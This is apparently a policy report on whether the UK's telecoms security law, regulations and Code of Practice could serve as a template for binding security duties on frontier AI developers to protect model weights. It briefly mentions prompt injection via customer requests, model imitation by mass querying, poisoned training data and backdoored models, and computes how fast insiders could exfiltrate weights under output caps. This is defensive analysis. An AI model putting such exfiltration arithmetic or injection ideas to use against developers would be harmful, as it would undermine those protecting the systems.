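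OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco and research staff in London. Rules on devices, staff vetting and access that applied only to the London offices would still help protect each company as a whole, because an attacker can use one researcher's account to get into systems elsewhere. The rules would not cover administrators in California, whose carelessness could also let attackers in. To cover those administrators, Parliament would have to regulate the whole company because part of it is in Britain, and a company could respond by moving its researchers out of London and keeping only sales staff there.

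Model weights stored in a UK data centre seem the closest match to a telecoms network, because the computers are in Britain. But while a telecoms law that covers only British equipment protects most British calls, a law that covers only the British copy of a model may protect very little, because every copy is the same and a thief will go for whichever is easiest to steal. Strong British rules would at least keep the British copy from being the easiest to steal.

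Under the telecoms rule, an AI developer would be responsible for the data centre it uses, and the hosting company would be only a supplier. Ofcom found signs that just under half of Tier 1 providers may not be applying the Code's supply-chain measures properly when their supplier is another telecoms provider, in some cases because the supplier would not accept oversight. An AI developer renting space from a much larger cloud company might face the same problem, which a direct duty on the host would avoid.

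A foreign developer might have no British presence and sell only through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's own computers. The American state laws reach such companies because, according to Crowell & Moring, they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. The version of the Illinois Act that the state Senate passed also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, from January 2027, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The UK could set a similar condition and require the developer to name someone in Britain who can accept legal documents, as Ofcom can already require of telecoms providers that have to register.

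Collecting a fine from such a company would be hard, so the practical sanction would be to ban British customers or cloud platforms from buying from it. If the developer complied, its security would improve everywhere. If it left the market, Britain would lose the product and the model's weights would be no safer. The sanction would therefore improve security only if the threat of it were enough to make the developer comply.

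A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer needs to protect them from theft. It may still have unreleased models and research to guard, and its users have an interest in knowing that nobody has tampered with the published files. The law would therefore have to treat a developer's published and unpublished models differently. Publishing a model would then be an easy way to end the duty to keep it secret. Few companies would give away their best product for that reason, but an undecided company might take it into account. A security Act could not prevent this without restricting publication, which would make it a licensing law for AI.

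Under California's text, a small British company that fine-tunes a published model would apparently not become a frontier developer, even if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, because the company must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The Illinois wording is looser, so a UK drafter should copy California's.

### What a developer can move abroad

A telecoms company that disliked the Act could sell its British business, but the buyer would take on the duties along with the masts. An AI developer could move its work abroad more easily. It can copy model weights to another country in hours and rent computers for its next training run almost anywhere. Staff move more slowly because they have families, visas and colleagues, and a laboratory the size of Google DeepMind could not leave London quickly without losing many of them. But a developer could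 avoid a law without closing an office, by hiring its next team in Zurich or San Francisco.

The risk of relocation depends heavily on what triggers the duty. A duty triggered by having staff or premises in Britain ends when a company moves them abroad, so it penalises the companies that have invested most in the country. A duty triggered by selling to British customers would still apply after such a move. The American state laws work this second way, which may help explain why they have not driven developers out. Developers have even supported some of them, as OpenAI did with the Illinois bill. But those laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, which costs far less than defending model weights against a foreign intelligence service, and the American market is much harder to give up than the British one.

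Contracts are a gentler way to impose security duties. The government can require any developer that sells to it to protect its model weights, wherever they are. It could set the same condition for companies that receive public money or cheap access to public computers. Foreign governments are unlikely to object to terms that their own companies agreed to. However, a developer can refuse the contract, and the government becomes less willing to enforce the terms as its departments come to depend on the product.

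The US government is the most likely source of opposition to anything stronger. The June 2026 executive order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and bars reading its section on frontier models as authorising mandatory licensing. Crowell & Moring also describes a December 2025 order that started a process that could lead to a federal standard overriding state AI laws. Since the White House resists regulation by states such as California, it is unlikely to welcome regulation by the UK.

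Yet the June order also makes it American policy to protect the country's intellectual property from theft by adversaries. A British law that made American companies harder to steal from would serve that policy. Washington would be more likely to object to the powers that come with the duty. Under the telecoms model, a British regulator could demand documents, order tests and send in inspectors, and would build up detailed knowledge of the weak points in America's most valuable laboratories. The US Stored Communications Act could also be an obstacle if an inspector asked for records of conversations with a model, because it limits when American service providers may give the contents of users' messages to a foreign government.

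### The order to Apple

Britain has already tried to make an American technology company change its security worldwide. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the means of giving the authorities access to data. The Act lets ministers send one to a company outside the UK and require action abroad. In February 2025, press reports disclosed that Apple had received one the month before. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an option that encrypts iCloud backups so that only the user can read them, and the reports said it covered users everywhere. The Home Office would not confirm that the order existed.

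Apple did not build the access. It stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, said that existing British users would have to switch it off, and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April 2025 the tribunal refused the government's request to keep the basic facts of the case secret. American politicians of both parties objected to the order, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the press reported a new order that covered only British users' data.

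The order to Apple would have weakened the protection of ordinary people's data, which caused much of the outrage. A duty to guard model weights, by contrast, would strengthen security, and it would be set out in a public Act of Parliament that applied to several companies, so Washington would find it harder to present as spying on Americans.

The case is still a warning about how far UK law can reach. Apple withdrew one product from Britain rather than comply or leave the country, which left British users with less protection than people elsewhere. An AI developer could just as easily withhold its best model from British customers. American pressure also appears to have been most effective against the demand's worldwide scope, since the order that reportedly replaced it was limited to Britain.

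A narrower duty would have a better chance of lasting. It could bind any company that trains a frontier model in Britain, stores unpublished weights there, or lets staff in Britain access them. Like the telecoms Code, it could also apply abroad, covering the overseas systems through which those staff access the weights. It would then bind Google DeepMind and the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic without claiming authority over everything their parent companies do in America. It would not cover a company that only sells to Britain through an API, so the government would have to deal with that company through contracts.

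## The regulations and the Code of Practice

A duty to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures is hard for a regulator to check, because Ofcom and a telecoms provider could honestly disagree about whether a network complied. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* therefore allows the Secretary of State to specify measures that providers must take, under section 105B to guard against a security compromise and under section 105D to respond to one. Ministers can specify a measure only if they consider it appropriate and proportionate. A provider that takes every specified measure may still have more to do, since the general duties continue to apply.

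A minister signed the UK Government's *Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022* on 1 September 2022, and they took effect a month later. Parliament could annul them but did not have to approve them first. The joint committee that checks the legal quality of such regulations drew them to the special attention of both Houses on 2 November 2022, according to the UK Parliament's *Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 Reading list*. They had been in force for a month by then, and neither House annulled them.

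### What the regulations require

A "security critical function" is any function whose operation is likely to have a material impact on the whole network or a material part of it. The core is an obvious example. Since the test is the effect on the network, a small mobile transmitter could also count if its failure would seriously reduce coverage or capacity.

| Subject | Main requirements | What an inspector could ask to see |
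|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Design the network so that a compromise in one part does not spread; be able to run it without people, equipment or data abroad | A written record of risks, renewed every 12 months and kept for three years |
| Data protection | Encrypt signals within the network; shield the computers that can change critical functions | Encryption and workstation settings |
| Monitoring | Record and analyse access to critical functions; raise an immediate alert when someone changes them by hand | 13 months of stored records |
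| Supply chain | Write security terms into contracts; plan for a supplier's failure | The contracts and a standing continuity plan |
| Access control | Limit who has access and how much they have | A list of everyone with access, apart from ordinary users |
| Recovery | Keep copies in the UK of the information needed to run the network | The copies |
| Governance | Make a person or committee at board level responsible; guard against insiders | The security policy and the name of whoever is responsible |
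| Yearly risk review | Assess the overall risk of a security compromise in the next 12 months | The written assessment |
| Patching | Install security fixes within a period that suits the severity of the risk | A written decision for any wait of more than 14 days |
| Testing | Imitate the techniques of real attackers | Test results |

Many of these requirements still contain the words "appropriate and proportionate", so some vagueness remains, but providers now have to leave evidence of their judgements. For example, a provider may take longer than 14 days to apply a security fix, but someone at an appropriate level of management has to make that decision and record it in writing. An inspector who knows little about the equipment can ask for the record, and a manager who has to sign it may think harder about the delay.

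A provider can keep tidy records of poor decisions. The testing rule partly guards against this by requiring that, as far as is reasonably practicable, the staff who would respond to an attack do not know how testers will carry out the tests and cannot anticipate them.

A few rules leave no room for judgement. Nobody in Iran, North Korea, China or Russia may use access that would let them cause a security compromise. Tools that monitor the network in real time, or analyse the content of communications, must not be stored in those countries or accessible from them. Although these rules are easy to check, they are crude because they stop an engineer on holiday in Shanghai from logging in but not a Chinese state agent who works in Birmingham.

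While the Bill was before Parliament, ministers published an illustrative version, DCMS's *Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2021*, which was stricter in some places. It barred access to the same monitoring tools from anywhere outside the UK and required providers to reduce their dependence on a single supplier for the equipment that connects directly to customers. The final regulations dropped the supplier requirement, so an operator can still buy all its radio equipment from one company as long as it manages the risks and has a written plan for an interruption in supply.

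### Following one requirement down the layers

Engineers sometimes need to change the settings of a router in the core of a mobile network. An attacker with the same access could redirect traffic or shut down part of the network. Section 105A requires only that the provider take appropriate and proportionate measures to reduce such risks.

The regulations are much more specific:

- The engineer must log in with multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a separate device. As far as is proportionate, the login must identify her individually.
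- A second authorised person must approve the change before she makes it.
- Her access must go no further than her work strictly requires.
- The provider must keep a record of what she accessed for at least 13 months.
- Her computer must not be open to signals from outside the network. If she works remotely, it may receive only those she needs to make authorised changes.

The current Code, DSIT's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), recommends that she use a privileged access workstation, a locked-down physical device for administrative work. She should not be able to open email or ordinary office software directly on it, because a malicious attachment could then give an attacker control of the network. The provider should build the first device in a clean environment, monitor it for unauthorised changes, and control the files that enter and leave it. DSIT also warns that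 if the device is too awkward to use, staff will find less secure ways to do their jobs.

Numbered measures in the Code then give the details. The workstation's disk must be fully encrypted. The provider must check the device's condition before granting access, and must quarantine any device that fails until it is fixed. If the engineer works for a contractor and the provider cannot run that check on her device, it must impose the same conditions by contract and verify that the contractor meets them. Contractors' access to network equipment also needs a matching trouble ticket or approved change reference, so an inspector can compare each login with the job that justified it.

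The regulations and the Code of Practice let Ofcom ask a provider whether its administrators use dedicated workstations and expect a yes or a no, which it could not have done with section 105A alone.

### Measures, wording and deadlines

Most of the Code's measures fall into a few groups. Some protect the management plane, the part of the network through which engineers configure and monitor everything else. Others cover the messages that networks exchange to set up and route connections, the routers in customers' homes, and the software that runs network functions on shared computers. A large set concerns suppliers, and the Code includes questions that providers can use to assess a vendor's security. DSIT stresses that vendors cannot pass or fail this assessment.

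The Code sets stricter standards for systems that control other critical functions. Providers should assume that a skilled attacker may already be inside these systems undetected, and should periodically rebuild them from a version known to be clean. Rebuilding would remove such an intruder, whereas most other measures are meant to keep intruders out.

DSIT uses three verbs to show how much freedom a provider has:

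- "Shall" means that there is probably only one technical solution that works.
- "Should" marks the best solution in most cases, although satisfactory alternatives exist.
- "May" means that several options are likely to be good enough.

The measures also have deadlines, even though the legal duties behind them already apply. DSIT explains that it would have been disproportionate to expect every provider to meet all its obligations from the first day. An early measure on backups gave Tier 1 providers until 31 March 2024 and Tier 2 providers until 31 March 2025. Some supplier measures applied first to new contracts and extend to all contracts by 31 March 2027. A provider that met the deadlines would have a good argument that it had moved at a proportionate pace.

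### What happens when a provider departs from the Code

Under section 105H, departing from the Code is not in itself a breach. Courts and Ofcom must take a provision of the Code into account only if it was in force at the time in question. Ofcom could not, for example, use wording that took effect in 2026 to judge what a provider did in 2024.

A provider might give its administrators ordinary laptops with an isolated software environment for sensitive work, instead of dedicated physical workstations. If Ofcom had reasonable grounds to suspect this, it could send a notice under section 105I identifying the relevant measure in the Code and the suspected failure to follow it. The provider would then have to confirm or deny the failure and explain why. Ofcom would still have to decide whether the laptops breached the regulations or the general duty. But the provider would be arguing against a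 published Code that the NCSC helped to write, and few companies are likely to do that unless the alternative saves them a lot of money.

The NCSC advises providers, but it will not tell them whether they comply with the law, and it will not report them to Ofcom if they don't. This policy partly addresses KCOM's worry that regulation would make companies less open with the NCSC, although providers must still report serious compromises to Ofcom themselves.

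Jersey copied the UK's structure in a framework that came into force in 2026, with duties in a statute, specified measures in an order, and technical guidance in a code. However, Jersey was regulating the same industry and could work from the UK's text, while a government writing a code for AI developers would have much less to copy.

### How ministers revise the Code

To issue or revise a code, the Secretary of State must publish a draft, consult Ofcom and the providers the code would apply to, and then lay the draft, with any changes, before Parliament for 40 days. Either House can block it by resolution during that time. Otherwise, the Secretary of State may issue it. The 40 days exclude any period when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. A code takes effect when the Secretary of State publishes it unless it gives another date.

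The first revision followed this route:

- **28 August to 22 October 2025:** the government consulted on its proposals and received 30 responses, none from a consumer group.
- **25 November 2025 to 28 January 2026:** it surveyed Tier 1 and Tier 2 providers about costs.
- **3 June 2026:** it laid the revised draft before Parliament.
- **14 July 2026:** DSIT issued version 1.1, two days after the 40 days ended.

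Version 1.1 of the Code of Practice is in force, more than three and a half years after the first version of December 2022. That interval is reasonable for network equipment that stays in service for many years, but would be long for AI developers.

Parliament's role also prevents ministers from linking the Code to other documents so that it updates when they do. The Code reproduces parts of the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's general guide to judging an organisation's security. The NCSC had revised that guide several times since the first Code, and some respondents to the consultation wanted providers to review its updates every year. In its response, *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026), the UK Government refused to tie the Code to a "live" version of the guide, because the Code could then change without Parliament seeing the changes.

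### What industry changed

The government proposed that providers restart network equipment at least monthly. Some malicious software exists only in a device's working memory and disappears when the device restarts. Providers replied that restarting large networks so often could cause outages and create more risk than it removed. The final Code recommends restarts as part of routine updates where feasible, and controlled restarts for high-risk equipment that routine updates would not restart.

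The draft added "shared sites" to the examples of the exposed edge, which means equipment in physically vulnerable places such as roadside cabinets. Under the Code, such equipment must not hold sensitive data or perform security critical functions. Respondents feared that the addition would cover secure data centres where several companies rent space, which might have forced them to move important equipment out. The government removed the reference and instead recommended that providers assess the risk of unauthorised access at shared sites.

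Industry also persuaded the government to drop a measure on installing intrusion detection systems for outgoing signalling messages. The government replaced a suggestion that providers check certain numbering data every two weeks with advice to check it as often as the risk requires, although some providers already checked it weekly.

The government did not relax its position on dedicated physical workstations for administrators, which it described as "required" for a secure environment. This is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same document that the Code is not the only way to comply. techUK's *Telecoms security and resilience* welcomed most of the changes but said the trade body would keep pressing for flexibility on workstations.

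The government was also reluctant to make any measure stricter after the consultation. When respondents asked for tougher treatment of outdated equipment and of interfaces exposed to the internet, it replied that adding burdens at that stage would be inappropriate. Officials who want a strict code therefore have to start with a strict draft, because requirements are easily dropped after consultation but rarely added.

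The deadlines moved too. techUK had asked for no new or amended measures before 31 March 2030. The government did not agree to that, but it delayed many of them:

| Deadline | Examples of new measures |
|---|---|
| March 2028 | Consider additional parts of the Cyber Assessment Framework; remove default passwords from test networks |
| December 2028 | Check SIM suppliers' certificates; scan automatically for vulnerabilities; use only trusted data and software in automated processes |
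| December 2029 | Rebuild equipment that skilled attackers are likely to target; secure the accounts that software uses to log in; document programming interfaces; disable unused connections |

When the government wanted to toughen a measure whose deadline had passed, it usually restored the old wording and put the addition in a new measure with a later date. This was fair to providers that had finished the work, but some known weaknesses will stay open for longer. The government defended the measure on test networks by citing a 2024 breach at Microsoft, in which attackers got in through an old test system, but providers still have until March 2028 to implement that measure.

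Some respondents complained that Ofcom's monitoring pushed them towards a "checklist" approach, although under the Code they were meant to think about risk as a whole. The government answered that Ofcom has to collect this information because its annual reports must cover how far providers have followed the Code. Jackson (2026), in *Gov Publish Response to Revision of UK Telecommunications Security Code*, repeated the complaint but judged most of the changes "fairly small to modest" after skimming them. Such complaints are probably unavoidable when an outsider can check the measures. If Ofcom counts the measures a provider has completed, the provider has good reason to complete them, even when the money would be better spent on a risk specific to its own network.

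### What compliance costs

The government expects the revision to have a low overall financial impact. DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026) estimates a one-off cost of £1.9 million to £3.2 million for each provider that makes the changes, followed by about £285,000 to £445,000 a year. If all 38 providers in Tiers 1 and 2 paid those amounts, the total would be roughly £72 million to £122 million up front and £11 million to £17 million a year after that. These figures exclude what providers had already spent on the original Code and regulations.

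DSIT calls the costs "minor" compared with the revenues of the whole sector, but the burden would differ greatly between companies. A one-off cost of £1.9 million to £3.2 million is at most about 0.3% of a year's turnover for a provider earning £1 billion, but 4% to 6% for one earning £50 million. The smaller company might well pay less, since it has less equipment to change. DSIT warns that costs will vary with size but does not give separate figures for the two tiers.

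The evidence behind the estimate is also thin, because only seven providers answered the cost survey. Most of the providers that gave figures expected modest or moderate costs for many of the changes, but a few gave estimates many times higher. The government attributed the spread partly to differences between networks and partly to how providers had interpreted the proposals. Providers named monthly restarts, shared sites and intrusion detection among the most expensive items, and the government withdrew or softened all three. It kept secure workstations for contractors' engineers in the Code, although providers had named those as a significant cost too. Many providers said that costs would fall if they had longer to do the work, which helps explain the later deadlines.

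DSIT did not prepare a full impact assessment for the revised Code. It reasoned that the Code is guidance and creates no new legal duties, so the government's rules on assessing new regulation do not apply. That is correct in law, but providers may have to defend any departure from the Code to Ofcom, so in practice they do not see it as optional. If the government revised a code for AI developers in the same way, it could impose substantial costs without having to publish a full account of them.

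## What a security code for AI developers would have to contain

The NCSC had studied phone networks for years before officials wrote the telecoms Code. Officials writing a code for AI developers would have less to work from, but since 2024 researchers, standards bodies and the developers themselves have published lists of security measures. These lists agree closely on ordinary protections and much less on how to stop state attackers.

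### RAND's five levels

Most of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They helped it list 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimate how easily five classes of attacker could carry out each one. RAND then defined a security level for each class and listed the measures that would probably stop attackers in that class.

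| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor authentication, access limits, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and the developer's own staff | A few central copies of the weights; software that makes them hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
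| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for models serving customers; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after every other layer had failed.

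In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to get there. SL4 also depended on an immature technology, confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor that runs only approved code. RAND did not consider the versions for AI chips ready for everyday use, and those versions did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with the chip.

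A drafter could not simply copy these lists into law. RAND describes them as benchmarks for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also considered only theft of the weights, so the lists are little help against sabotage or the theft of research methods.

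### Attempts to specify SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out its first draft, with input from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The draft requires all work on the protected models to take place on a network with no outside connection. Systems that need the weights themselves sit in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each within a single building. An enclave's outgoing link is physically too slow for a thief to steal the weights through it, so larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave, because every program needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it runs there.

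The draft deliberately starts with measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, or whether training across several sites is practical if data has to move by physical media. They also found gaps in current AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of their protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still treats stronger hardware protection for weights as a research problem. The UK could not yet require anyone to meet SL5, although a design for it now exists.

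### Codes that already exist

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and ETSI, the European standards body, based a technical specification on it that spring. The specification has 13 principles, divided into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. They include identifying and protecting assets and making humans responsible for AI systems. ETSI then turned the specification into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard also draws on guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

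The ETSI standard would be a useful bottom layer. Foreign companies may already follow it, and a British regulator that asked for it could not easily be accused of inventing its own rules. But it is a baseline for AI systems in general, most of which no foreign intelligence service would try to steal. ETSI also says that the standard is not meant for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them. That exclusion is reasonable for a university, but a frontier AI developer's most valuable system may well be one it has not decided to release.

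The EU has gone further for the most capable models. The security part of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits developers that sign it to a security goal, which names the attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover at least outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders. A developer apparently has to include states only if it expects them to attack. The EU code then lists measures for reaching the goal:

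- a register of every device and place that holds the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- hardened software for staff who work with the weights
- background checks on people with access
- outside testing of the defences

A developer can choose other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, and it stops applying to a model once the developer publishes its weights. UK drafters could copy both exceptions, which deal sensibly with published models.

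### What developers promise

Developers have also written their own security standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for its more dangerous models, which aims to protect weights against "most attackers". These include criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover states that design a new attack for a chosen target, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against those.

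Other developers promised less. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's report, complained that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo added that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers had made no public security commitments.

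Outsiders know little about what the companies actually do. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claimed that no company met SL3. Neither judgement is based on an inspection, and both are more than a year old.

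According to Nevo, AI developers underinvest in security because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise and because heavy spending on security puts a company behind its rivals. DCMS gave much the same explanation for underinvestment by telecoms operators. Voluntary standards are also easy to withdraw. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A binding code would hold every covered company to the same minimum, so none could gain an advantage by dropping below it.

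*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in models, prefers voluntary American standards because they would give clear guidance "without imposing rigid mandates". A code on the UK model would be less rigid than that implies, since a company could depart from it and explain why. The harder objection is that nobody yet knows the right measures for the top levels, so a binding code might entrench bad ones.

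### Which telecoms measures carry over

| Telecoms measure | What an AI code could do with it |
|---|---|
| Locked-down workstations for administrators | Keep |
| A second person approves important changes | Keep, and extend to copying weights |
| Access records kept for 13 months | Keep |
| Security terms in supplier contracts | Keep, and include cloud companies and suppliers of training data |
| A written decision for any security fix that takes more than 14 days | Keep, with shorter limits |
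| Checks on insiders | Keep, with stricter vetting |
| No sensitive data in exposed equipment | Rewrite |
| Protection of signalling messages | Rewrite |
| Spare copies of essential information | Rewrite, so that spare copies of weights are few and well guarded |

An engineer who runs the servers holding a model's weights can do the same kind of damage as one who runs the core of a phone network, and much the same defences apply. RAND's measures are often close to the Code's. The Code recommends periodically rebuilding critical systems from a clean version, for example, and RAND's SL3 calls for frequent comparison with a protected master copy. RAND is stricter on security fixes, allowing seven days for critical updates to live systems and two for staff devices.

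Vetting would have to be tougher than in telecoms. RAND recommends background checks on all staff at SL3, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights. It also warns that foreign intelligence recruiters can lie about who they are. They might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that leaking a file would slow it down. Britain already runs security checks on contractors' staff who handle classified work, and ministers could extend them to AI developers. But people are usually expected to have lived in the UK for several years to pass those checks, and developers recruit from all over the world.

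The rule that keeps sensitive data out of exposed equipment at the network edge, such as roadside cabinets, is harder to apply to AI developers. A developer's most exposed point is the public interface to its model, and the weights have to sit close behind it because the model cannot answer without them. The equivalent rule would therefore require a narrow, closely examined channel between the interface and the machines that hold the weights, and the channel would let only questions in and answers out.

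Customer requests are the nearest match to signalling messages. An attacker can hide instructions in a request that trick the system into running code, or send a huge number of questions to imitate the model. At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many requests one account can make and searching for unusual patterns, including patterns spread across many accounts. It considers these defences less reliable than ordinary security measures because the field is new. The telecoms Code's "may" would therefore suit them better than its "should".

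Some protections that AI developers need have no equivalent in the telecoms Code.

**Limits on copying weights out.** A phone network exists to move large amounts of data, but an AI developer can cap the data leaving the machines that hold a model's weights. A large model's weights may take up a terabyte or more, while its answers are tiny, so a cap can leave room for the answers and still make stealing the weights take years. For SL4, RAND suggests a hardware cap of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At six characters a word, this allows roughly 260 words a second, which might be enough for a research system but not for a popular chatbot, unless the developer ran many separately capped copies. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such caps work at all, and RAND wants more research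 before anyone sets a threshold.

**Protection of weights in use.** Encryption protects stored weights, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them during use, and the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it is important. Since it depends on what chip makers sell, the code could require it only where suitable chips exist.

**Training data.** Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks have cleared it, and to have people review what the checks flag. They concede that the best checks cannot yet stop a sophisticated attacker. A code could still require developers to record where their data came from and to use fingerprints that reveal any later change to a model. *AI Integrity* recommends both measures.

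**Research secrets.** A rival can learn a valuable method from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five further levels for protecting such methods, built on compartments that keep most staff from learning a whole idea. The telecoms rule that staff should have no more access than their work requires follows the same principle, but at the higher levels a developer would also have to restrict travel, remote work and communication. A first version of the code could reasonably stop at the third level, which adds formal classification, compartments and controls on insiders.

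### One requirement in full: who may read the weights

The most useful requirement in an AI code would probably be a limit on who can read a model's weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both leaks appear to have come from people to whom the company had given the weights, so a firewall would not have prevented either leak.

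The Act could simply require developers to take appropriate and proportionate measures to prevent anyone from reading or copying the weights of an unpublished frontier model without permission. The regulations and the code would then add detail, as they do for telecoms. The figures below come mainly from RAND's SL3.

| Regulation | Code measure | Evidence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a list of every person, software account and AI agent that can read the weights | Compare the list each month with the permissions the systems actually grant | The list, and a fresh record of permissions to set beside it |
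| Give access only where the work strictly requires it | At most 100 people with limited output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies; permissions expire unless someone renews them | A reason and an expiry date for each name |
| Limit how much anyone can take out | Give each researcher a fixed allowance, within a total for the whole company | Monthly totals, and an attempt to exceed the limit while the inspector watches |
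| Let nobody copy the weights alone | Several people approve each copy, including a senior executive | A register of copies with the approvals, and a scan for copies missing from it |
| Record and review access | Keep records for 13 months where the people they describe cannot edit them; screen those people every six months | The records, and a sample of screening dates |

Suppose a researcher wants to study how a model represents deception. Much of the popular software for this work needs to read all the weights, which RAND's SL3 would not allow outside an isolated network. She could work in an isolated room and take nothing out electronically, or she could run her program on a machine that returns limited results, with the developer logging how much she received. An inspector could later pick her name from the access list and ask why she was given access, when it expires and how much she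 received each month.

A code would need to limit researchers' total output as well as each person's. RAND suggests that a researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled the accounts of all 100 researchers could do it in 10 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, because a thief could take a compressed version or only part of the model. That would cut the time to a month or less. As an alternative, RAND gives the example of a total limit of 1% of the weights per year. For the same model, that is 10 gigabytes a year, or about eight megabytes a month for each of the 100 researchers. They might find that too little for their work, so officials would have to ask them what limits would be practical.

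The limits on how many people can access the weights belong in the code, not the regulations, because RAND's experts disagreed about them. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. With the limits in the code, a developer could give 200 people limited access and justify this by showing that its total output was unusually low. The regulations should still mention software accounts and AI agents. Otherwise a developer could comply by naming 20 people while a program that hundreds of staff can use continues to read the weights.

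### What it would cost

SL3 looks affordable for a company that trains frontier models. RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger. A developer with 3,000 employees would need 150 people, who would cost about £45 million a year at an assumed £300,000 each. Equipment and software would add to that, but *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

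The top level, SL5, is far harder to reach than the others. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them. He gives no breakdown, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale. He also argues that no existing facility can both run frontier systems at full capacity and defend them against a determined state. A British code that required SL5 today would in effect stop companies from training models in Britain.

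Research would also slow down, although nobody appears to have measured by how much. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post written in a personal capacity by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts long waits for approval, fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with, and limits on exporting experimental results. It argues that safety research might suffer more than other work because much of it consists of probing the newest model in many ways. A law meant to reduce danger should take these effects into account, although the post concludes that companies should accept them.

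A code could spread the burden by requiring developers to prepare for higher security levels before requiring them to reach those levels. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo argues that developing the security tools does not in itself slow anyone down. The code could require SL3 now and, by a later date, a tested plan for reaching SL4 that covers the buildings and chips that take longest to obtain. The telecoms Code already staggers its deadlines.

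### Whether a code can keep pace

The telecoms Code took more than ten months to revise, and AI developers release new models every few months. A code that described today's systems could be out of date before it took effect.

This objection is strongest for defences built around the model itself. RAND expected its advice on detecting malicious inputs and outputs to change rapidly. It also warned that limits on outgoing data could stop working if much smaller models became dangerous, because a thief could copy out a small file quickly. A measure that set a fixed limit in gigabytes might therefore be useless two years later.

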